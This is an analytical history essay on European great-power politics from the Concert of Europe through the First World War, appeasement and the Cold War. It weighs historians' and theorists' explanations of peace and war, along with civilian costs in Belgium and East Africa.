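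Belgium escaped the partition that Poland had suffered, although it also lay between stronger neighbours and French officials privately suggested dividing it. No great power had been ready to fight for Poland, but Britain did not want any rival on the coast facing it and had a navy to enforce this. Belgium also benefited from the Polish rising, which kept the Russian army occupied at the decisive moment.

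### Counting the dead

The best-known statistic in favour of the nineteenth-century system comes from Schroeder's *The 19th-Century International System* (1986). Using figures compiled by Jack Levy, Schroeder found 1,858,000 battlefield deaths in European wars from 1715 to 1792 and 635,000 from 1815 to 1914. That is roughly 24,000 a year in the earlier period and 6,400 in the later one, a ratio of about 3.8 to 1. Adjusting for the near doubling of Europe's population, Schroeder put the ratio per head at between 7 and 8 to 1.

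The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio depends heavily on a few large wars. According to the online compilation *Statistics of Wars, Oppressions and Atrocities of the Eighteenth Century*, Levy put deaths in the Seven Years' War at 992,000, more than half of Schroeder's total for the earlier period. Without that war, the eighteenth-century rate falls to about 11,000 a year, or 1.8 times the later rate, without adjusting for population. Dropping the bloodiest war from the later period too would widen the gap again. Schroeder denied that any one war produced the difference, and a substantial difference remains, though it is much smaller than 8 to 1.

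The choice of dates matters even more. Schroeder left out the wars of 1792 to 1815 because counting them would require counting the First World War too. That war killed about nine million soldiers, so including both would reverse the raw comparison. A reader could conclude that the nineteenth-century system made great-power wars rarer and shorter until it failed, and that its failure took more lives than the peace had saved.

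The totals also cover a whole century, though the Concert worked well for only the first 39 years. Schroeder answers that both centuries began calm, turned violent and became calmer again, and he reports roughly the same ratio of deaths between them in each phase. If exhaustion alone produced calm, the years after 1715 should have been about as peaceful as those after 1815. But the figures can't show whether diplomacy, armies or luck made the difference, and they omit most of the people governments killed while putting down revolts.

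### Why the peace held

Exhaustion and fear of revolution made governments cautious in 1815. Schroeder argues that this is not enough to explain the peace, because earlier wars had been almost as costly, the Thirty Years' War was probably worse, and statesmen who badly wanted peace after them had failed to keep it. He also points to 1848, when revolutions spread across the continent and most of the men who had made the peace of 1815 were gone. Yet by 1850 no two great powers had fought, no international border had moved and no government had torn up a treaty.

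The older explanation for the peace is that the settlement restored a balanced distribution of power. Schroeder rejects it because Britain at sea and Russia on land were far stronger than the others and much harder to attack. Slantchev puts the armies of 1816 at 800,000 soldiers for Russia, 255,000 for Britain, 220,000 for Austria, 132,000 for France and 130,000 for Prussia. On these figures Russia had more soldiers than the other four combined, enough to destroy them all in Niou and Ordeshook's model. Slantchev notes that army size exaggerates Russia's strength because many of its troops were poorly prepared. Still, the numbers make it hard to argue that equal power kept the peace.

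In Schroeder's account, Britain led in western Europe and Russia in the east, and other states could tolerate this because neither used its full strength and both left room for smaller spheres of influence. Governments usually restrained a power by what he calls grouping, drawing it into a joint decision and pressing it to respect treaties. It also helped that colonial quarrels no longer spread easily to Europe, and that buffers such as the German Confederation separated the great powers and gave them something to manage together. Schroeder thinks most governments supported this system because they had learned from the wars of 1792 to 1815 that expansion did not make them secure.

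Gruner (1992) objects that the settlement was a reformed balance among many states of different sizes, with built-in checks. The historian Enno Kraehe accepted that two powers stood out but described their relationship as a bipolar balance. This dispute is partly about words. Schroeder reserves "equilibrium" for a balance of rights and security and "balance of power" for the eighteenth-century contest, but Kronenbitter points out that people at the time did not consistently make this distinction. The events of January 1815 and the deterrence of Prussia in 1830 look like ordinary balancing, but Russia's restraint over Greece does not, since no coalition was ready to fight Russia.

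Jervis argued in *From Balance to Concert* that concerts follow large wars against a would-be hegemon. In his account, balancing requires several roughly equal states that want to survive, are free to ally with anyone and treat war as a normal tool of policy. A long war against one aggressor weakens the last two conditions. Governments become more afraid of war and of the revolutions it may cause, while the victors have grown used to working together and regard the defeated state as an unsuitable ally, and both changes make cooperation more attractive.

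This explains the timing well, but the events at Vienna fit it less neatly. Within a year of defeating France, Austria and Britain allied with it against two of their own partners. Slantchev adds that the great wars that ended in 1648, 1763 and 1918 did not make governments give up force. The victors of 1918 and 1945 also tried to keep working together, but both attempts soon broke down, so a war against a would-be hegemon may be necessary for a concert but can't be sufficient. Humphreys points out in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics* that if concerts arise only after such wars, nobody can build one to prevent the next war.

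Slantchev assumes that governments wanted much the same things as before and that the new map changed what they could do to their advantage. He calls the settlement self-enforcing, meaning that every power had reason to keep to it without an outside authority to enforce it. The powers strong enough to overturn it were satisfied with what they got at Vienna, and the dissatisfied ones expected resistance. This is close to Powell's result that war is least likely when each state's possessions match its strength. No power had to defend the whole settlement, because any important change would harm some group of powers strong enough to stop it.

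He looked for evidence in cases where a dissatisfied state tested the others and backed down, as France did in 1840. Prussia did the same in 1850, when it tried to form a German union under its own leadership and gave way at Olmütz after both it and Austria had mobilised. These cases support his view better than Schroeder's, since threats of force rather than respect for treaties settled both.

Russia is harder for Slantchev to explain. He argues that it held back because it had already gained Poland and valued the system that protected its gains. But Catherine II had also made large gains in Poland and had kept expanding. Schroeder's explanation for why Russia was easier to satisfy in 1815 is a change of outlook, but Slantchev is right that Schroeder does not explain where that change came from.

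The meetings may also have helped. Jennifer Mitzen argues in *Power in Concert* that states found it harder to abandon their policies after justifying them to one another in a common forum. Lindley concluded that the meetings clarified the powers' intentions, which helped them threaten each other effectively and avoid miscalculation. In Fearon's terms, the meetings reduced private information.

### Revolts in Italy, Spain and Poland

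The great powers had reason to worry about revolutions in small countries even when they had no sympathy for the rulers. Müller explains in *The Concert of Europe* that unrest in a weak state tended to attract stronger ones, which competed for influence and could end up fighting each other. The great powers often dealt with this danger by letting one of them crush the revolt.

In 1820, revolutionaries in Spain and Naples forced their kings to accept constitutions, and a revolt in Piedmont followed in 1821. Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they had a right to intervene where a revolution threatened other states. Britain rejected the general principle but accepted that Austria had a special interest in Italy. Austrian troops restored the king's absolute power in Naples and helped to put down the rising in Piedmont in 1821. French troops restored Ferdinand VII's absolute power in Spain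 in 1823, after a congress at Verona. Ferdinand had the liberal leader Rafael del Riego hanged, and thousands of Spaniards went to prison or into exile. Austria and France had followed the powers' own rules closely. They consulted the others, annexed nothing and eventually withdrew.

Poland suffered most. The Vienna settlement had given Alexander a Polish kingdom with its own constitution, parliament and army. After the rising of November 1830, the Polish parliament deposed Nicholas as king, and Russia fought a full-scale war in response. Its army took Warsaw in September 1831. Nicholas abolished the constitution and the separate army and closed the university in Warsaw. Several thousand Poles fled abroad, many to France. The French public strongly sympathized with the Poles, but the French foreign minister merely told parliament that calm reigned in Warsaw. No power intervened, though all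 had signed the treaty that created the kingdom.

Schroeder separates the Vienna system, which regulated relations between states, from the repression inside them that the Austrian minister Metternich promoted. He points out that liberal and authoritarian governments alike intervened or stayed out according to their interests. Schroeder's distinction is reasonable, but it would not have helped the Poles or the Spanish liberals. In the eighteenth century, a rival great power might have armed them. The agreement that kept the great powers at peace also left such rebels without a foreign protector, although the Greeks and Belgians gained their states through the same conferences.

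### The Crimean War

The settlement of 1815 did not cover the Ottoman Empire, where Britain and Russia were most likely to clash. Napoleon III, who became emperor of France in 1852, saw an opportunity there to escape the limits imposed on his country. A dispute between France and Russia over the rights of Catholic and Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire led Russia to demand a formal right to protect the Sultan's Orthodox subjects. Tsar Nicholas I probably expected Austria to support him, since his troops had helped it defeat the Hungarian revolution in 1849. He also thought Britain and France were unlikely to act together.

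In July 1853, Russian troops occupied the Danubian Principalities, which Russia had once given up in exchange for Polish territory. Representatives of Austria, Britain, France and Prussia drafted a compromise in Vienna. Nicholas accepted it, but the Sultan asked for changes, and the Ottoman Empire declared war in October. Britain and France entered the war on the Ottoman side in March 1854. Conference diplomacy failed because Nicholas consulted the other powers only after he had acted, and by then neither London nor Paris wanted the crisis to end well for him.

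The Crimean War stayed smaller than it might have been. Britain and France pressed Austria and Prussia to join, but Sardinia-Piedmont was the only neutral that did. Palmerston wanted to take large territories from Russia but could not persuade his cabinet. Schroeder sees this as evidence that the system still restrained governments. Even so, hundreds of thousands of soldiers died, most of them from disease.

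The peace signed in Paris in 1856 barred Russia from keeping a navy on the Black Sea and took some of its land near the Danube. The powers had avoided treating France this way in 1815. Russia stopped defending the settlement and began looking for ways to change it. Slantchev compares two crises over Schleswig, a duchy that the Danish crown and German nationalists both claimed. In 1848 Russia, with British and French support, forced Prussia to back down. In 1864 Russia did nothing, and Prussia and Austria took the duchy. France had already joined Sardinia-Piedmont in a war against Austria in 1859, and Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. During this last war, Russia renounced the limits on its Black Sea fleet.

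Slantchev concludes that Russia was more important to the settlement than the settlement was to Russia. Such a self-enforcing arrangement lasts only while its strongest members are content, and it has no means of keeping them content. He doubts that the settlement could have contained Prussia for much longer anyway, because the Rhineland territory that Prussia had reluctantly accepted in 1815 turned out to have the coal for Prussian industry.

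### The London conference of 1912 and 1913

The great powers kept calling conferences after 1871, though by the 1890s they were dividing into two alliances. The last conference to keep the great powers out of a war began in December 1912. Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro had attacked the Ottoman Empire that October and taken most of its remaining land in Europe. Serbian troops reached the Adriatic, where Austria-Hungary would not let Serbia keep a port. Russia supported Serbia, and both empires strengthened their forces along their common border.

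Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, met regularly in London with the ambassadors of Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, France and Italy. They agreed to create an independent Albania, which kept Serbia away from the sea, and to give Serbia several inland towns in exchange. Austria-Hungary and Russia reduced their forces in March 1913. In April, Montenegro captured Scutari, a town the powers had assigned to Albania, but a naval blockade and an Austrian threat of war made Montenegro's king give it up. Germany had urged Austria-Hungary to show restraint, and Grey had not automatically taken Russia's side, so the two alliances did not simply line up against each other.

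As in 1830, the conference did more to protect the great powers from each other than to protect the people living in the disputed land. It left perhaps half of all Albanians outside Albania, many of them in Kosovo under Serbian rule. The Balkan states fought a second war over the land they had won in June 1913, and the powers did not stop it. An international commission organised by the Carnegie Endowment found that armies on all sides had burned villages and killed civilians.

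In October 1913 Serbian troops were still in northern Albania, in breach of the London agreement. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an eight-day ultimatum instead of going back to the conference, and Serbia withdrew. Several ministers in Vienna concluded that threatening Serbia directly worked better than negotiating with the other powers.

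## The outbreak of the First World War

In the summer of 1914, Austria-Hungary again threatened Serbia instead of going to a conference. By then Europe's great powers had formed two groups of roughly equal strength, and each group had good reason to fear a war with the other. By 4 August, five of the six great powers were at war.

### Two blocs, 1879 to 1907

In October 1879, Germany and Austria-Hungary promised to help each other with all their forces if Russia attacked either. Italy joined them in 1882, mainly for protection against France, forming the Triple Alliance. Bismarck also made a secret treaty with Russia, but his successors let it lapse in 1890. Russia, though an autocracy, then turned to republican France. Under a convention that took effect in January 1894, each would fight Germany if Germany attacked the other. If any member of the Triple Alliance mobilised, France and Russia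 would both mobilise at once, without consulting first.

Britain's main colonial rivals in the 1890s were France and Russia, and it settled its quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. The agreement with France gave Britain a free hand in Egypt and France a free hand in Morocco. The agreement with Russia divided much of Persia into spheres of influence without the Persian government's consent. Neither agreement obliged Britain to fight, but many Germans regarded the resulting Triple Entente as encirclement.

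The balance between the blocs depended on Britain. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), Paul Kennedy gives Germany and Austria-Hungary together about 19 per cent of world manufacturing in 1913, against 14 per cent for France and Russia. France and Russia had more men under arms, about 2.3 million against 1.3 million. With Britain included, the Entente's share of manufacturing doubled to 28 per cent, but no treaty settled whether Britain would join a war.

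The continental alliances were defensive on paper, and governments needed their own people to believe the war was defensive. Each government therefore wanted its enemy to look like the attacker, and this affected what it did in the last days of July.

### From Sarajevo to Belgium

On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife in Sarajevo. The head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, though his government had not approved it. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars and hoped to unite with the Serbs under Austrian rule. Several men in Vienna had wanted to fight Serbia for years, and the archduke had been one of those holding them back (Mombauer 2018, *July Crisis 1914*).

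Austria-Hungary needed to know whether Germany would support it. On 5 July, Kaiser Wilhelm II told the Austrian ambassador that Germany would stand by its ally even if war with Russia followed, and that Vienna should not delay. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg confirmed this assurance, which historians call the blank cheque.

Two days later, Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed that a purely diplomatic success would be worthless. They decided to make demands that Serbia was almost certain to refuse, and only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, dissented. They then waited, partly because many soldiers were on leave for the harvest. They also wanted the French president, who was visiting St Petersburg from 21 to 23 July, to be at sea when the demands became known.

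Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum at 6 p.m. on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours. Serbia accepted almost everything, but would not let Austrian officials take part in the murder investigation on its soil. The Austrian minister in Belgrade, who had orders to break off relations whatever the answer, left at once. When Wilhelm read the reply, he thought every reason for war had gone.

Russia began preparatory military measures on 26 July. The same day, Sir Edward Grey proposed that the German, French and Italian ambassadors meet him in London, as they had during the Balkan Wars. Germany declined on 27 July, saying that it could not bring its ally before a European court. It forwarded other British proposals to Austria-Hungary without much conviction, and Austria-Hungary did not take them up. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July and soon bombarded Belgrade.

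Bethmann Hollweg finally urged restraint on Vienna during the night of 29 July, after Grey had warned that Britain might not stay neutral. The German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, meanwhile encouraged the Austrians to hurry. Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it after a telegram from Wilhelm, and ordered it again on 30 July. Austria-Hungary followed on 31 July, and Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising.

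Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, and both Germany and France mobilised. That day a mistaken report from the German ambassador in London raised hopes that Britain might stay out, and Wilhelm wanted to send the whole army east. Moltke told him this was impossible, because the war plan required an attack on France. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August, and Germany demanded free passage through Belgium, which refused. Germany declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain, a guarantor of Belgian neutrality since 1839, declared war that night. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel had started the crisis, did not declare war on Russia until 6 August.

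### Were the allies chained together?

Waltz attributed the outbreak of war in 1914 to the equality of the great powers. Each depended on its allies, so it could not let one be destroyed, however recklessly that ally behaved. If Austria-Hungary fell, Germany would be alone between France and Russia, and if Germany defeated France, Russia would face Germany without its main ally. Theorists call it chain-ganging when allies draw each other into war this way.

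Waltz also thought that great powers in a multipolar system are tempted to leave the fighting to others. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, objected that a theory explains nothing if it can account for any policy and its opposite. They proposed that whether states join the fighting or leave it to others depends on what governments believe about attack and defence. Governments that expect a quick conquest think an ally may be beaten before help arrives, so they have to commit in advance and fight from the first day, while those that expect a slow one can wait.

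Russia gave France little help during the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and France concluded that losing Russian support was a greater danger than being drawn into Russian quarrels. In 1912 the French defence minister reproached the Russian attaché for Russia's weak response to Austrian military measures in the Balkans.

Russian officers at first resisted French pressure for an early offensive. As late as 1910, their general staff expected Germany's main attack to come in the east, and the Russian attaché in Berlin insisted that Russia should not attack until its whole army had assembled. Over the next few years, Russian planners came to believe that Germany would attack France first and might defeat it within weeks. Some recommended waiting while Germany exhausted itself in the west. Instead, Russia invaded East Prussia in August 1914, before its army was ready, and lost a force of about 100,000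 men at Tannenberg.

Britain, protected by the Channel and its navy, made no binding promise and initially sent only about four divisions. This supports Christensen and Snyder's argument, because the power that felt safest was the least tightly bound to its partners.

But the chain does not explain how the crisis began. Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argued that chain-ganging did not cause the First World War, its usual example. The events of early July support this. Austria-Hungary asked Germany for permission, and Germany gave it and pressed for speed. When the German ambassador in Vienna advised caution on his own initiative, Wilhelm called this "very stupid". Italy, also an ally, stayed neutral. Germany had held Austria-Hungary back during the Balkan Wars, so the stronger member of an alliance could restrain a reckless partner if it wanted to.

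Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had never tried to explain the outbreak, only why European wars spread across the continent. Read that way, their theory survives, but it does not explain the decisions of 5 and 7 July.

Grey had to weigh the two dangers of an alliance against each other. If he promised to support France and Russia, they might take more risks. If he did not, Germany might hope for British neutrality and take more risks itself. He left both sides uncertain, and his cabinet was too divided to allow a promise anyway. Some historians believe an earlier declaration would have made Germany accept mediation. Mombauer thinks this can only be speculation and that it would be unfair to treat Grey's hesitation as a cause of the war.

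### War now rather than later

Preventive war is a plausible explanation for the German assurance. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards its western border, under a programme due to finish in 1917. Moltke and other German generals had long advised fighting "the sooner the better", and they told the politicians that Germany could still win. Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, told his fellow ministers on 7 July that war with Russia was eventually unavoidable and that they should act before their enemies did.

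This fear fits Powell's model of a large and rapid shift in power. Russia could not credibly promise in 1914 not to use its greater strength in 1917. The forecast of Russian strength was doubtful, since the Russian army was soon losing badly and the state collapsed in 1917. But leaders acted on what they expected, and Mombauer notes that people in London and Paris also worried about how strong Russia would become.

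The best objection is that Bethmann Hollweg did not think he was starting that war. The historian William Mulligan explains that when German leaders gave Austria-Hungary their assurance, they expected it to strike Serbia immediately and present Europe with a fait accompli. They thought that Russia was unready, and that the Tsar would not defend a state accused of sheltering the murderers of an heir to a throne. Bethmann Hollweg believed that if a European war had to come, 1914 was better than a few years later, but on 5 July he did not think one was probable. When it became probable, he and Wilhelm tried to limit what they had promised.

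A government determined on preventive war would not have done this. Bethmann Hollweg was gambling, and either result seemed tolerable to him. If Russia backed down, the Entente might break apart, and if Russia fought, Germany would have its war before the Russian reforms took effect. Fear of Russian growth therefore explains why he accepted the risk better than it explains what he wanted. That fear also did not lead him to seek a bargain with Russia first.

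### The advantage of moving first

Preventive war differs from preemptive war, in which a state strikes because it believes its enemy is about to. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that a principal cause of the First World War was the belief that attackers had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence, but Europe's armies thought these favoured the attacker. Ferdinand Foch, a future French marshal, argued that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each fires once a minute, he reasoned, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute, and if each fires ten times, they fire 10,000 more. His calculation assumed that a man in a trench is as easy to hit as one running towards it.

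Van Evera argues that this belief makes small differences in preparation matter enormously. If a few extra divisions can decide who conquers whom, a state gains a great deal by mobilising a day or two earlier and has a reason to hide its plans until the last moment, which leaves diplomats less time. The belief also makes threatened states cling to their allies and encourages them to fight before a favourable moment passes.

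The events of 30 July to 4 August fit this explanation. Germany's plan relied on defeating France before Russia was ready, so each day of Russian mobilisation left Germany less time. German troops also had to take the Belgian fortress of Liège quickly. The quarrel over Serbia led to an invasion of Belgium largely because the German army had prepared for a war that began with one.

Other steps are hard to explain if leaders thought the first blow would settle the war. Austria-Hungary waited almost four weeks to issue its ultimatum. France withdrew its troops ten kilometres from the border. Germany's leaders waited for Russia to mobilise because they wanted German socialists and trade unions to support the war as a defence against the Tsar. William Mulligan's survey in 1914-1918-Online, *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, concludes that mobilisation plans in those days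 gave up the military advantage of a sudden strike for the political advantage of seeming to be attacked.

A more basic objection is that there may never have been a Schlieffen Plan, the design for a quick defeat of France. Historians began to argue over this after the Cold War, when military papers that had been inaccessible for decades returned to Germany. Terence Zuber, whose books include *The Real German War Plan 1904-1914*, denied that such a plan had guided the army, while other specialists defended the older account.

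Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, used the newer research to argue against Van Evera's kind of explanation. He argued that German leaders knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody, and that fear of their enemies moving first was not why they attacked. Jack Snyder disputed his case in a 2008 exchange, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*. Lieber's evidence is strongest against the idea that everyone expected a short war. Generals who expected a long war could still believe that Germany had a better chance if it attacked, and its army did attack through Belgium at once.

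### German ambition

Lieber himself concluded that Germany provoked the war to dominate the continent. The German historian Fritz Fischer had made a similar argument in the 1960s. He held that German leaders had planned a war of aggression since Wilhelm met his military chiefs in December 1912, partly because elites wanted to avoid political reform at home. Fischer blamed Germany's isolation on its own threatening moves over Morocco and the Balkans. He also publicised a programme that Bethmann Hollweg approved in September 1914, which would have weakened France permanently, pushed Russia back and made Belgium a vassal state.

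By the 1970s many historians accepted much of this. The usual objection is that the documents may not prove Germany planned the war. The September programme dates from a month after the war began, when Paris seemed about to fall, and governments at war often want more than they would have gone to war for. Wilhelm's angry notes in the margins of reports may show a plan or merely his temper, and historians still dispute the importance of the meeting in 1912. His attempts in the last days of July to hold back Austria-Hungary also fit poorly with a plan made nineteen months earlier.

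Later research has spread the responsibility more widely. Samuel Williamson showed that the leaders in Vienna had their own reasons for fighting Serbia and did not simply carry out German wishes. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark criticised French encouragement of Russia and blamed the Russian mobilisations for escalating the crisis. Thomas Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) found Vienna and Berlin the most reckless. Both books reject placing most of the blame on one country, as Mulligan's survey points out, but Mombauer thinks that responsibility, though shared, was not equal. Vienna ruled out a diplomatic victory in advance, whereas London sought a diplomatic solution until the last days.

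Her judgement fits the dates best. Austria-Hungary chose a local war, and Germany accepted the risk of a European one because it expected its position to get worse. The alliances and war plans then spread the war within a week. The distribution of power did not force either government's decision, since both had decided differently in 1912 and 1913. Lebow (2014), in *What can International Relations Theory learn from the origins of World War I?*, argues that recent historical work is a serious problem for balance-of-power theory and other theories, and that leaders tended to exaggerate the constraints on them.

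### The opposite mistake in the 1930s

Twenty years later, the same four European powers faced each other again, with Germany threatening to dominate the rest. This time its rivals did too little to stop it. Britain and France let Hitler reoccupy the Rhineland in 1936, and in September 1938 they agreed at Munich that he could have the Czechoslovak borderlands. Czechoslovakia's government had no seat at the meeting. Stalin said in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire.

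Christensen and Snyder argue that the trenches of 1914 to 1918 taught governments that defence was strong and wars were slow, so each thought it could safely let others take the first blow. Stalin expected a long war in the west that would exhaust both sides. According to his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, he asked when France collapsed in 1940, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Armies had overestimated the offensive in 1914, then underestimated it after tanks and aircraft had made quick conquests possible.

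Waiting made Germany much harder to fight. In 1938 Czechoslovakia had 34 good divisions behind strong fortifications, and Germany would have needed most of its army to defeat them. Christensen and Snyder estimate that this would have given France a seven-to-one advantage in the west. Germany had 517 bunkers on its western border then and 11,283 a year later, when France and Britain declared war over Poland. France had refused to fight in 1938, when conditions were better, but fought in 1939 because Britain was now willing to help. That year Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland, as their predecessors had done in the eighteenth century.

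Christensen and Snyder partly concede a difficulty with this explanation. In 1938 General Gamelin, the French chief of staff, warned French politicians that an attack on Germany would be another Somme, but assured the British prime minister that a joint offensive would succeed. His estimate changed with his audience, so the wish to leave the burden to Britain may have produced the belief in defence. Some British and French leaders also badly wanted to avoid another war, whatever they thought about tanks. The theory is tested on only two cases, the same two it was designed to explain.

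The crises of 1914 and the 1930s are enough to show that multipolarity doesn't by itself produce the right amount of balancing. Europe had a similar number of rival powers, in much the same places, in both periods, but they spread a Balkan war across the continent in 1914 and let Hitler take countries one at a time in the 1930s.

### Did the balance work?

The First World War supports the claim that rivals prevent hegemony. A coalition stopped Germany from dominating Europe and defeated it in November 1918, but only narrowly. Germany had beaten Russia, and under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk in March 1918 it gained control of much of eastern Europe. The western allies depended heavily on American money and supplies, and about two million American soldiers had reached France by the end of the war. As in earlier European wars, the balance depended on help from a power at the edge of the system.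 Austria-Hungary, one of the six great powers of 1914, ceased to exist, and Germany tried again to dominate Europe within a generation.

According to Mulligan's survey, Niall Ferguson and John Charmley both thought Britain should have stayed out of the war because it could have lived with a German-led Europe. Germany's intentions for Belgium in 1914 are a reason to ask whether smaller countries could have lived with it too.

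The balance failed to keep the peace. Most counts put the military dead at nine to ten million. The French historian Antoine Prost argued that governments had underestimated their losses, and History News Network's *WWI dead and shell shock figures 'significantly underestimated'* gives his total as more than ten million, half a million above most recent estimates.

1914-1918-Online's *War Losses* calls the number of civilian deaths "much more conjectural" than the number of military deaths, and Prost's chapter *The dead* explains that the main difficulty is deciding which civilian deaths to ascribe to the war. Estimates run from about six million to the 13 million given by the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The total depends on how historians treat the Armenian genocide, in which Ottoman forces killed perhaps a million people or more, and deaths from hunger, disease and the Russian civil war.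 Most totals leave out the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which killed tens of millions and spread partly through the movement of troops.

### Belgium under occupation

Belgium had no quarrel with any of the powers, and its neutrality was meant to keep them apart. Germany invaded it in 1914 because it was the easiest way into France. In *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), John Horne and Alan Kramer count 5,521 Belgian civilians whom German troops deliberately killed in the first months of the war. At Dinant, on 23 August, the troops killed 674 people, including young children. At Leuven they killed 248 and burned the university library.

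German officers claimed that civilians had shot at their men. Horne and Kramer concluded that this was almost entirely a delusion, fed by memories of French irregulars in 1870 and by panicked soldiers firing on one another. The art historian Ulrich Keller argued in 2017 that there had been more irregular resistance than Horne and Kramer allowed, but other historians strongly criticised his use of the German testimony. Even if a civilian had fired on the troops, that would not have justified shooting the residents of a whole street.

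More than a million Belgians fled, most of them at first to the Netherlands. Those who stayed lived under German rule for four years, in a country that normally imported most of its grain. Britain and Germany were both prepared to let them go hungry. Britain's blockade stopped food from reaching Germany and therefore Belgium, while the German government held that feeding Belgians was not its responsibility. The Commission for Relief in Belgium, a private organisation run by the American engineer Herbert Hoover, persuaded Britain to let food through and Germany not to seize it. It supplied more than seven million Belgians, nearly the whole population.

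Germany took Belgian machinery and raw materials, which put many people out of work, and then used their unemployment as a reason to conscript them for labour. From October 1916 it deported about 120,000 Belgian workers, roughly half of them to Germany and half to labour behind the front. Around 2,500 died. Protests from neutral countries helped end the deportations to Germany in early 1917, but forced labour near the front continued.

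The victors restored Belgium's independence in 1918. The guarantee saved the state but could not protect the people living in it during the war.

### The carriers of East Africa

People in East Africa had even less to do with the Balkan quarrel. The Berlin agreement of 1885 allowed colonies in the Congo basin, including German East Africa, to stay neutral in a European war. Belgium proposed neutrality in August 1914, but Britain and France refused, and the British navy attacked the coast of what is now Tanzania within days. The German commander, Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck, knew he could not win, but he kept fighting until November 1918 to tie down troops who might otherwise go to Europe.

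His campaign covered enormous distances with few railways or roads, and tsetse flies killed the horses and oxen. The armies therefore relied on people, who usually carried about 25 kilograms each. This was very wasteful, because a man who carried food and ate one kilogram of it a day would eat his whole load on a march of twelve or thirteen days each way and deliver nothing. The further an army moved from its railway, the more carriers it needed just to feed other carriers.

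Britain conscripted most of its carriers. A 1915 law let officials in British East Africa, now Kenya, take men for military labour at low wages, and in 1917 a mass levy took more than 100,000 in a few months. The carriers died mainly of dysentery, malaria and pneumonia, because they marched through the rains with little clothing and ate badly cooked or unfamiliar food. Relatively few were killed in the fighting.

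Edward Paice estimates in *Tip and Run* (2007) that about 95,000 of the roughly one million carriers who served the British forces died. Some 45,000 of the dead came from British East Africa, about one in eight of its adult men. These figures are probably too low, because officials lost track of men who deserted or died on the way home. In 2021 a committee of the Commonwealth War Graves Commission, which maintains the graves of the empire's war dead, reported that between 116,000 and 350,000 people who died serving the empire were not commemorated by name, or possibly not at all. Most were East Africans and Egyptians.

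The other armies treated their porters no better. Lettow-Vorbeck's force often left its porters unpaid and did not count those who died. Belgium conscripted roughly a quarter of a million porters in the Congo for its part of the campaign, while Germany was forcing Belgians to work in Europe.

Armies on both sides also seized grain and cattle from the villages they passed. When the rains failed, the villagers had no reserves. In the Ugogo region of central Tanzania, famine killed about 30,000 of some 150,000 inhabitants between 1917 and 1920, according to a 1990 article by the historian Gregory Maddox. Paice puts civilian famine deaths in German East Africa, which then included Rwanda and Burundi, at 300,000, but nobody kept records that would make such a figure reliable.

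After the war, the victors divided the colony. Britain took most of it as a League of Nations mandate, and Belgium received Rwanda and Burundi, partly as a reward for its campaign there.

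## The Cold War and its wars in third countries

The United States and the Soviet Union came out of the Second World War far stronger than any other state. For more than forty years they competed across the world without going to war with each other. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called these decades the long peace, but millions of people died in civil wars and invasions outside Europe. In many of these wars, one or both superpowers armed the combatants.

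### Why the superpowers did not fight each other

Waltz attributed this to there being only two leading powers, which had to watch each other and relied mainly on their own arms. No ally was important enough to drag either of them into a war. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, the United States forced them to withdraw and did not have to fear losing their support. Even China's break with the Soviet Union around 1960 did not upset the balance. Waltz admitted that a superpower in this position tends to overreact, because any distant quarrel can look like a gain for its rival. He considered this less dangerous than the miscalculations of a multipolar system, though the American war in Vietnam shows how much overreaction could harm the people of a small country.

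Nuclear deterrence is a different explanation. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949, and by the late 1960s each side had enough missiles in submarines and protected silos to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. In Powell's example of two states disputing a territory worth 1, suppose war would destroy 99 per cent of its value. A state with a 60 per cent chance of winning then expects 0.006 from fighting, and its opponent expects 0.004, so almost any division of the territory is better than war for both. But this holds only if the weapons would survive a first strike. If they would not, each side has a strong reason to fire before it loses them.

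The two explanations are hard to tell apart because there was only one Cold War, and bipolarity and nuclear weapons arrived within a few years of each other. From 1945 to 1949 the world was bipolar but only the United States had the bomb, and the superpowers stayed at peace even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. But both were recovering from a world war, and four years is too short to prove much. Other rivals provide some evidence for deterrence. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Indian and Pakistani troops fought at Kargil in 1999. In both cases the two states had nuclear weapons and kept the fighting small, though they were not the world's two leading powers.

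The political scientist John Mueller argued that the superpowers would have avoided war even without nuclear weapons, because both remembered the Second World War and were fairly content with what they had gained from it. This resembles Slantchev's explanation of the peace after 1815. In 1979 Waltz gave bipolarity most of the credit for the Cold War peace, but he later gave much more of it to nuclear weapons.

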